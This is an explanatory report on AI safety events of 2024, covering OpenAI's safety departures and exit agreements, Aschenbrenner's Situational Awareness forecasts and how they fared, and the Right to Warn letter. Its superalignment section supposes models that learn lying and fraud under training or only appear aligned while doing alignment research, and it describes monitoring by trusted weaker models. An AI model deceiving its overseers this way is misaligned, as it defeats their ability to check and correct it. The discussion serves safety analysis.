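# AI safety in June 2024: Situational Awareness, the Right to Warn letter and Safe Superintelligence

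## OpenAI's safety departures and exit agreements, May and June 2024

In May and June 2024, several people who had worked on safety at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, resigned or spoke publicly about how the company was building advanced AI. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its research on controlling future AI systems, left in mid-May. Days later, the news site Vox revealed contracts under which departing employees promised never to criticise OpenAI. In June, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that spring, published a long forecast. Current and former staff of AI companies then asked in an open letter for a right to warn the public, and Sutskever later announced a new company.

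OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are frontier AI companies, meaning they train the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI's declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work a human expert can do. Superintelligence, which is further off, is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, distinguished the two in its newsletter by describing AGI in terms of breadth, the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks as people can. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend.

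### The Superalignment team and its computing power

Companies align today's models largely through human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs and training favours those rated well. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. A system much more capable than its raters could produce a plan or a program whose faults nobody can find, and training would then reward whatever looked right.

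OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to work on aligning superintelligent AI. Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Leike, the head of alignment, would lead it, and they aimed to solve the core technical questions within four years. They planned first to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do the rest. To align that first system, they would use AI models to help people evaluate other models' work, and study how models generalize human supervision to tasks that people cannot check. They would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings. Finally, the team would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. Sutskever and Leike's standard for success was to convince other machine learning and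 safety researchers that the problem had been solved.

OpenAI promised this effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly from graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. The 20% applied only to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total grew tenfold, the pledge would be 2% of the new total.

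Less than a year later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Kahn, an editor at Fortune, relied on about six anonymous people who knew the team's work. They said the team drew on the ordinary quarterly budget, and that OpenAI's managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors between budget rounds. Five of them said the shortage was worst after the failed removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023; one said the problem had existed since the team began.

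Nobody seems to have settled how to count the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had pledged. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get a fifth every year, 5% a year for four years, or a percent or two at first and nearly everything in the fourth year. In the last case, OpenAI could have delivered almost nothing by May 2024 and still have been on schedule. Computing power used by other teams could also have counted, since OpenAI had made the pledge to the problem of superintelligence alignment and expected several teams to contribute. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, so the exact fraction is unknown. Still, if OpenAI had regarded itself as on schedule, it would have had little reason to keep turning down requests from the group it had called its chief bet on the problem.

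### The departures of May 2024

On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and other OpenAI board members voted to remove Altman, saying he was not "consistently candid" with the board. Employees and investors revolted, Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever lost his board seat.

Sutskever never returned to work after that, according to Kahn's sources, and had no part in directing the team. They thought his absence mattered for the computing budget because nobody else on the team had the standing to argue for it. He announced his departure on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI presented its new model GPT-4o, and wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike followed within hours, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, writing only "I resigned."

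On Friday, 17 May, Leike gave his reasons for leaving on X. He wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power, which made its research harder and harder to do. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other groups. By the end of May, Leike had joined Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, to continue the same kind of research.

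Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and replied that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match each new model. They stressed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn saw this as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing those then in development. That description is a little unfair to the old team, whose plan was mostly experimental. The real disagreement was over how much to spend now on systems that did not yet exist.

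Kahn counted at least six safety staff besides Sutskever and Leike who had left in the preceding months. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced on 22 May that she had quit. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that she shared Leike's concerns and also called for better decision-making, accountability and documentation.

On 28 May OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations. Its four members were Altman, the chief executive, and the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. With Altman as a member, the committee could hardly be an outside check on him. He left it in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

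### How the exit agreements worked

Leike's two-word message had set off days of speculation, and hardly anyone who had left OpenAI was willing to talk. Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who had seen the papers OpenAI gave departing employees, offered a reason in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024).

The scheme depended on how OpenAI paid its staff. Much of their pay was equity, a stake in the company that "vests" over time. Employees have earned their equity once it vests, and at most technology companies they can count on keeping it. Because OpenAI was a private company, holders could not sell their equity on the stock market. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets investors buy shares from its staff. Vested equity could be worth millions of dollars on paper and bring in nothing until OpenAI allowed a sale.

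Departing employees had 60 days to sign a "general release" or lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. A general release is ordinarily a waiver of legal claims, and someone who saw the term on joining might have expected nothing more. The document OpenAI sent also contained a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, with no end date. Another clause prohibited even acknowledging that the agreement existed, so former employees who signed could neither criticise OpenAI nor explain their silence.

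*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, traces these lifelong promises not to disparage the company to at least 2017 and notes that signers took on unlimited personal liability for later harm to its finances or reputation.

Piper's second article, which Vox published on 22 May, showed how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. In two cases the termination papers expired after seven days, although the release itself allowed 60. OpenAI refused one employee's request for another week to review them, and warned another, who wanted two more weeks, that not signing could affect the equity. Most people signed. When one former employee hired a lawyer and held out, OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel his equity but told him he would be excluded from all future tender offers, which would have left him unable to sell it.

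Both threats were based on the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity. The papers contained the 60-day rule. They also let the company reduce to zero the vested stake of anyone it dismissed, and decide at its sole discretion who could take part in a tender offer.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, refused to sign the exit agreement when he left. He quit in April 2024 because, he told Vox, he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. After a LessWrong user, simeon_c, suggested that donors compensate him, Kokotajlo wrote on the site that the equity he was giving up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. When asked, he clarified that this total included the equity, which was therefore worth between five and six times the rest of the family's net worth. TIME later put the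 equity's value at about $2 million.

Turning down the exit agreement left him free to criticise OpenAI and to tell people that he had refused it. He still could not disclose the company's secrets, because he was bound by a confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. When he wrote about his decision, he was not yet sure what he wanted to say, or whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

### Altman's apology and the signed documents

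After Piper's first article, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources inside the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Altman apologised on 18 May. He conceded that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but repeated that OpenAI had never used it. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

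The documents that Vox published four days later cast doubt on Altman's claim that he did not know about the clauses. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation papers on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Vox asked how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer. Altman may have signed without reading the clauses, since chief executives sign many documents. But these papers governed most of what his employees earned, and two other senior executives had signed the documents that put them into effect. If he did not know about the clauses, he had been careless about something that mattered a great deal to his staff.

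OpenAI's claim that it never took back vested equity may well be true, and nobody has produced a case to the contrary. But it is a weak defence, because a threat that makes nearly everyone sign rarely has to be carried out. Kokotajlo's case is also consistent with the claim, since he left in April and still had some of his 60 days to sign when OpenAI backed down.

OpenAI backed down on 23 May in a notice to former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company promised not to cancel vested units whether or not the person had signed, which covered Kokotajlo too. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former employees from the old one "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless OpenAI had made the same promise in return. By 31 July it had told a group of US senators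 that it had voided the provisions for all current and former employees. In a letter to Altman, Senator Warren's office (2024) cited that assurance and asked for copies of the notices and the revised documents.

### Who could sell

The notice did not change the tender offers. On 11 June, CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024) described how OpenAI had run three rounds of share sales since 2021, based on internal documents. Former employees usually sold months after current staff. In at least two rounds, they could sell no more than $2 million each, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. Those who had gone to competitors could not join the tender and had to sell in separately arranged deals.

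OpenAI said it held separate rounds to avoid delaying sales by current staff, and because the law required it to give all sellers in one tender the same information, which it did not want rivals to see. It added that every eligible seller had received the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed. These reasons are plausible, but they do not explain the lower limit on how much former employees could sell.

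Former staff worried more about another clause, which let OpenAI buy out former employees at any time at "fair market value". They had been filing tax forms that listed the fair market value of each grant as $0, so they asked whether OpenAI could take their shares for nothing. OpenAI replied that it had never required a repurchase at that price.

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat to vested equity was "egregious and unusual." Control over resale is more common, and Doug Brayley of the law firm Ropes & Gray told CNBC that private companies generally keep wide discretion over the resale of their shares. OpenAI had used that control for the same purpose as the threat, to get departing employees to sign the exit agreement.

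Later that month OpenAI told staff that current and former employees could take part equally in its yearly tender offers. Fortune (2024) mentioned this change when it reported that the company had loosened its rules for a sale that December. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) describes a later plan for current and former employees to sell about $6 billion in shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

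### Anthropic's agreements

At the end of June, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a similar claim there about Anthropic, which Leike had just joined. He wrote that the company had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to disparage it or mention the promise. He cited private information that he could not share.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that Anthropic now thought this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on the point. Habryka objected to that word because the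 agreements he had seen plainly forbade any mention of the clause. In a follow-up, preserved in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was not denying that it had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements. He said signers could now disclose them regardless of their original wording, though the company would still honour its existing obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

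Anthropic's secrecy was similar to OpenAI's and did similar damage, since outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was silent by choice. But severance is normally extra money offered to departing employees, so someone who refused Anthropic's terms would miss a payment, while someone who refused OpenAI's risked losing years of pay already earned. Habryka himself knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity. He declined to estimate how many people had signed, and McCandlish gave no number.

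## Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness essays

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company dismissed him in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety research document that was not sensitive. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that OpenAI considered this a leak of sensitive information.

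On 4 June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the whole job of an AI researcher, his test for AGI, and that superintelligence could follow within about a year. He expected the US government to take charge along the way. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique for the legal site Lawfare, pointed out that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on this thesis, so he stood to gain if other people believed it.

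### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner makes his forecast by extrapolating past trends. He measures progress by the growth in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. He counts this growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, so two OOMs are a hundredfold increase. In the first essay, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he adds up the OOMs between OpenAI's language models GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), then estimates how many more the industry would add by the end of 2027.

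| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | about 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute in total | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |

Five orders of magnitude (OOMs) is a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading company could train its equal in about a minute by 2027. Aschenbrenner compared the last jump of this size to going from the abilities of a preschooler to those of a smart high-school student, and he thought another could take models to the level of the best experts.

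Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs is somewhat generous. He puts each trend at about 0.5 OOMs a year, which adds up to 4 OOMs over four years. If algorithms supply 2 OOMs, computing power has to supply the other 3, which is the top of his range, and his own table of training clusters reaches that point only around 2028. One missing OOM would not refute the argument, because nobody knew how many OOMs lay between GPT-4 and an automated AI researcher. His comparison of models to children of different school ages is meant to fill that gap in knowledge, but it is weak evidence, and he calls it "difficult and flawed" himself. Kannegieter objected that GPT-4 and teenagers do not belong on one scale, because GPT-4 failed at things a teenager can do, such as multiplying long numbers, and managed others that few teenagers can.

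Aschenbrenner left a third kind of progress, which he calls "unhobbling", out of the total because he could not measure it well. Unhobbling covers changes that let a model use abilities it already has. One example is RLHF. He cites a finding that people rated a small model with RLHF as highly as a model more than 100 times its size without it. Another is chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. On a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, GPT-4's success rate rose from 5% to nearly 40% through further training, tools and supporting software.

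Aschenbrenner expected large gains from letting models think for longer. Models in 2024 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), which he likened to a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would be more like several months. In an experiment with the board game Hex, about 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation during play had made up for 1 order of magnitude less in training. If language models behaved similarly, 4 orders of magnitude more thinking might be worth 3 orders of magnitude more training. He thought that longer thinking and the ability to use a computer would together turn chatbots into something like remote workers, able to spend weeks on a project by themselves.

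The main uncertainty Aschenbrenner named was a shortage of data. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on over 15 trillion tokens, while Common Crawl, a copy of much of the internet, held only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Repeating text helps, but the benefit drops quickly after about 16 passes. He conceded that progress would plateau without a new method, but argued that models could learn more from less data by practising, as a student works through a maths textbook, gets problems wrong and tries again. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had first copied human games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself.

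Kannegieter replied that a game of Go has a clear winner and most tasks do not, so it is hard to know what to reward. He also thought that language models could not reason and that nobody knew how to stop them from making things up. As evidence he cited a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% in July 2024 and people averaged 84%. He was right that Aschenbrenner had offered only a hope, not a solution, for the data shortage. But that hope has largely been fulfilled, and Kannegieter's unqualified claim that language models cannot reason now looks wrong. Dubach (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, counts longer thinking among the predictions confirmed by May 2026, along with the saturation of GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions on which the best model had scored about 60% when the essays came out.

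### The intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that begins once AI systems do AI research themselves. Aschenbrenner's account of one, in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, starts with his forecast that the industry would have tens of millions of GPUs by 2027. Assuming that a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute, he estimated that these GPUs could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading company.

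He then supposed that this workforce would speed up algorithmic progress only tenfold. A decade of progress at the trend rate of 0.5 OOMs a year would take one year, and the resulting 5 OOMs would be a jump about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He called tenfold conservative, since research labour would have grown about a millionfold.

The objection Aschenbrenner took most seriously was that researchers also need computing power for experiments, and automated researchers would have no more of it than people do. He accepted that this rules out a millionfold speed-up, but thought they could get at least ten times as much out of the same chips. They could test ideas at small scale, as the inventors of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had done with eight GPUs. Colleagues told him that avoiding bugs and worthless experiments would alone save a factor of 3 to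 10 on most projects. Each gain in efficiency would also free computing power for more experiments.

His friend James Bradbury made the same objection using the example of universities, which have tens of thousands of machine learning researchers but contribute little to progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributed this to a lack of computing power. Aschenbrenner answered that only a few thousand of these researchers were good enough to count, that most had been working on other things, and that they did not know the companies' unpublished methods. These are fair reasons to think academics are a poor test case, but they do not show that the companies' own researchers would get far without more chips.

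Aschenbrenner also considered the worry that ideas get harder to find. He estimated that algorithms had become 100 times more efficient in four years while the research staff at a leading company had grown perhaps tenfold. If so, each round of progress would supply more automated researchers than the next round needs, and progress could sustain itself. But this calculation omits the growth in computing power, which for training was also a hundredfold in four years, at 0.5 OOMs a year. If computing power for experiments grew at a similar rate, much of the progress may have come from running more experiments, and extra researchers alone would achieve less. The tenfold speed-up is therefore a judgement, and the whole one-year timetable depends on it.

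Aschenbrenner allowed for a slower course. In that version, AI engineers speed up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027. A year later, systems that automate more than 90% of research make it at least three times as fast. The tenfold pace arrives in 2028 or 2029.

### Aligning systems that people cannot check

Fast progress would leave little time to correct mistakes, and Aschenbrenner expected RLHF to fail once people could no longer judge a model's work. His example in *IIIc. Superalignment* is a million lines of code in a programming language the AI system invented, which no human rater could check for security holes. He also imagines a model trained by trial and error to make money. If lying and fraud bring in money, training will reinforce them unless somebody notices.

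His plan has two stages and largely follows the one OpenAI had announced for the Superalignment team. In the first, people would align systems somewhat more capable than themselves, using methods the team had planned to develop. Aschenbrenner had worked on one of the team's experiments, in which a larger model supervised by a smaller one outperformed its supervisor but fell short of its own full ability. He also wanted people to read a model's chain of thought for signs of lying, as long as it stayed in plain English and reflected the model's actual reasoning.

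Once people trusted these systems, they would use them to do the research needed to align much more capable ones. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to be ready to devote a large fraction of their computing power to this work. He also wanted defences in case alignment failed, including data centres cut off from outside networks and less capable but trusted models monitoring the stronger ones.

The plan depends on the handover between the two stages. A system that only appears aligned could produce alignment research that only appears sound, and by then people would have trouble telling the difference. Aschenbrenner himself asked how anyone would know that the automated researchers were being honest. His optimism depended partly on training carrying over to new situations, as when models trained on English feedback also behave well in French. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team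 wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That remark concerns models people can still test fairly well. It weakens one of the main reasons for expecting the first stage to work, though it does not refute the plan.

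### Lab security and a government project

Aschenbrenner thought that none of this would help if another country stole the results. The security chapter of *Situational Awareness* distinguishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, from algorithmic secrets, the knowledge of how to build it. Weights would matter most once AGI existed, but the secrets already mattered because companies were then working out how to get past the data shortage. He thought those methods could help a rival as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. Thousands of people had access to the secrets, though he guessed that only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security in the industry, rated itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4.

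Aschenbrenner predicted that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they changed course quickly. He believed that protection against a determined state would require isolated data centres, security clearances and constant monitoring of staff, and that only a government could provide these. He argued that any one company would lose ground to its competitors if such measures slowed it by 10%, but that the country would be better off if all of them accepted the delay.

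In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He argued that no chief executive should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that companies racing one another would not slow down for safety. He thought officials would act late and then all at once, as they had with Covid in March 2020.

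Aschenbrenner called a government AI project inevitable, but such a project could take very different forms. The government could contract with AI companies as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which build weapons and remain private, or it could put the merged research teams under something like military security. The first is likely enough that predicting it isn't bold. Most of his argument about a single chain of command requires something much closer to the second.

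Kannegieter worried about how such predictions affect the people who believe them. Leaders who think a contest for survival will end within three years can justify almost anything, and he cited the red scares and the domino theory that led the United States into Vietnam. Surveyed AI researchers had given a 50% chance that AI research would be automated by 2060. If AGI took just ten years longer than Aschenbrenner expected, there would be time for safety research and for building trust between countries, and drastic measures taken in 2024 would have been a mistake. Aschenbrenner could reply that waiting is worse if he is right, since good security takes years to build. That is a strong case for better security, which would be useful on either timetable, but a much weaker case for treating AI development as a war.

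### The record by December 2026

Aschenbrenner's infrastructure forecasts have held up well. He expected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year by 2027. Serrari Group's *Global AI Investment Set to Top $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $581 billion for 2026 in the United States alone, and puts the world total above $1 trillion. This estimate may define AI investment more broadly than he did, but the American part alone exceeds his worldwide figure for 2026.

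Public data up to June 2025 also roughly fitted his trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, with wide margins of error. But the largest confirmed training run used only 100,000 to 150,000 top-end chips, when his trend implied about 300,000.

Two later scorecards need some care because AI systems helped produce both. For *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) had Claude do the analysis in March 2026 and Google's Gemini criticise it. Edison (2026) warned that AI had probably written more than 30% of *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard with the same name as the essays. Edison graded three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge.

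Harris called revenue the clearest miss, since Aschenbrenner had predicted an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the top company had reached $60 billion. But Aschenbrenner wrote only that a company like Google or Microsoft might "plausibly" reach $100 billion by about 2026, and he got the mid-2026 date from what he called a very naive extrapolation of revenue doubling every six months. By his own later figures, Anthropic's annual rate has since grown from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026, doubling in less than four months on average. He expected the $100 billion milestone somewhat too early, but he also underestimated how fast a leading AI company could grow.

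Edison counts one clear miss, the prediction that open models would fade. Aschenbrenner expected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to end up a couple of years behind the best private ones. In late 2026 the best of them were Chinese and only some months behind. This matters for his geopolitical argument because American companies gain less from guarding their secrets if Chinese companies can nearly match them anyway. But he had said America would keep its lead only if it kept those secrets, and the small gap does not show whether they leaked or Chinese researchers found comparable methods themselves. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes the New Yorker's Stephen Witt, who counts Chinese spying on AI companies among the predictions that came true, though spying on a company does not mean obtaining the key to AGI.

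In his review, Dubach counts eight technical and infrastructure predictions as confirmed and eight political and economic ones as falsified. The equal totals depend on which predictions he chose, but the split makes sense because spending and computing power had followed steady trends for years, while government action is less regular.

So far Washington has done much less than Aschenbrenner predicted. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They remain separate competitors. The accord looks like the voluntary promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which Aschenbrenner had mentioned as a model for how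 the companies might later agree to merge. His prediction runs to 2028, so it has not failed yet.

No one can grade Aschenbrenner's forecast of "AGI by 2027" before the end of 2027. He has kept to it even though his fund lost 67% in July 2026, when its bets on AI stocks, made with borrowed money, went wrong. The fund was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reported these figures from a letter of 24 November in which he told investors to expect superintelligence in 2028.

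*巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Aschenbrenner also made nearer-term forecasts in the letter. He expected Claude to do half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, and automated researchers to surpass human ones by the end of that year. Faisal (2026), in *AI Is Now Building Itself*, reported that Aschenbrenner expected about three years' worth of progress in 2027, the same threefold pace as in the slower scenario he had sketched in 2024. Aschenbrenner noted in the letter that he had assumed the curve behind the Claude dates rather than fitting it to data.

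## The Right to Warn letter and protection for AI whistleblowers

On 4 June 2024, the day Aschenbrenner published his essays, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked the companies to stop silencing and punishing staff who speak up about the risks of AI. Eleven signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

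No Anthropic staff signed the letter, contrary to some press reports. One signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, had worked at Anthropic earlier, as VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for 'right to warn'* noted. In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *OpenAI #8*, Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at either company. He signed partly to show that the appeal was not only about OpenAI, which the letter never criticises by name.

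### The argument of the letter

The signatories thought AI could bring great benefits but also serious harm, from deeper inequality to a loss of control that ends in human extinction. They hoped that scientists, policymakers and the public could help reduce these risks. But AI companies knew far more than outsiders about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked, and had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public.

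The companies also have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signatories doubted that special corporate structures, such as OpenAI's non-profit board, would change that. Without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks involve nothing illegal.

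The letter's legal argument holds up. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that one federal law protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger", but only if they work for the government. Laws for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, though New York's is an exception.

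The letter was also right to emphasize confidentiality. Beth Barnes of METR had signed OpenAI's exit agreement but said its ban on criticism had never much affected what she did. She thought confidentiality agreements held people back more, because they cover anything a person saw inside the company. She thought the same of informal pressure, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's former colleagues. When OpenAI released former staff from the non-disparagement clause that May, it left both obstacles in place.

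### What the four principles would allow

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company would not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. It would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
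4. It would not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Under the fourth principle, staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and they should start with the anonymous process if an adequate one exists. If none exists, they remain free to go to the public.

Suppose an employee tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Her managers planned four weeks for the test but give her one, because the release date is fixed. The model passes, and she thinks the test was too short to mean anything. No law requires the test, so she has no crime to report.

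The first and third principles would let her say in public that her company tests its models too hastily, but she could not support this with the confidential schedule or results. The second would let her send those details anonymously to the board, a regulator and an outside body of experts. If they all ignored her and the company went ahead, the fourth would protect her when she published the schedule and her reasons for doubting the results. She would still have to leave out the test questions, which the public doesn't need and which might help someone build a weapon. If her company had no adequate anonymous process, she could go public immediately.

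The example is plausible. Senator Warren's office quoted a former OpenAI employee who said safety work was "rushed and not very solid" because the company had a shipping date to meet.

### OpenAI's reply and Joshua Achiam's objection

OpenAI told the New York Times that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial." It said it would keep engaging with governments and others, but did not say whether it accepted any of the letter's four principles. Google declined to comment.

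The company gave a more useful answer in a letter to a group of senators on 31 July. It said it had opened an "Integrity Line" in March 2024 for staff to raise concerns anonymously, including about AI safety. Its handbook also allowed them to report to any government agency. This meets part of the second principle. But the signatories had also asked for a route to an independent organisation, access for former employees and verifiable anonymity, none of which a company hotline provides by itself.

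Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the letter. (He later led OpenAI's mission alignment team, which has since been disbanded, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.) Achiam agreed that some form of whistleblower protection is necessary. But he thought the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that secrets from frontier AI companies can be dangerous. He wrote that staff had always been free to worry about AGI in public as long as they kept confidential information to themselves, and that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings if they abandoned that rule. He would have asked only for the freedom to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

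"Carte blanche" is too strong for a principle that puts other channels first and rules out unnecessary disclosure. But Achiam had found a real gap, because the letter doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, or how serious a risk must be before someone may publish secrets about it. In practice the employee would decide, which comes fairly close to what he feared at a company without a proper channel.

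A company could remove most of the danger by building a good channel. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two of the signatories, explained that the letter was meant to get companies to do so. Achiam's narrower version would not put that pressure on companies, and it would not help the tester in the example, whose evidence is all confidential.

Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed Achiam's point about trust. She wrote that colleagues included her in discussions of product launches, even though they knew she might delay the launches, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This shows that safety staff can object and still be included in such discussions. But Askell was objecting inside the company, while Achiam was worried about people who might disclose company secrets to outsiders.

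Mowshowitz thought the fourth principle went too far, though not as far as Achiam claimed. He believed that no company could credibly promise not to retaliate, and that the threat of disclosure would do a lot of damage. He preferred that people break confidentiality only in extreme cases and accept the consequences, although he thought companies should at least not sue or blacklist them. That works if someone is willing to accept those consequences, as Kokotajlo was, but the six anonymous signatures suggest that many people with something to say are not.

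### The complaint to the SEC and the questions from Congress

Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, said that his law firm had filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of one or more current or former employees. The firm filed it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and followed up on 1 July 2024 with a letter to the SEC's chairman.

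The complaint alleged that OpenAI's contracts broke an SEC rule that forbids companies to obstruct people who want to report possible breaches of securities law. According to the whistleblowers, the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for such reports, and staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that OpenAI made employees waive the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers. These charges are serious, but none of them concerns the safety of an AI system. The whistleblowers could go to a regulator because the contracts might have broken securities law, but the tester in the example would have no regulator to go to.

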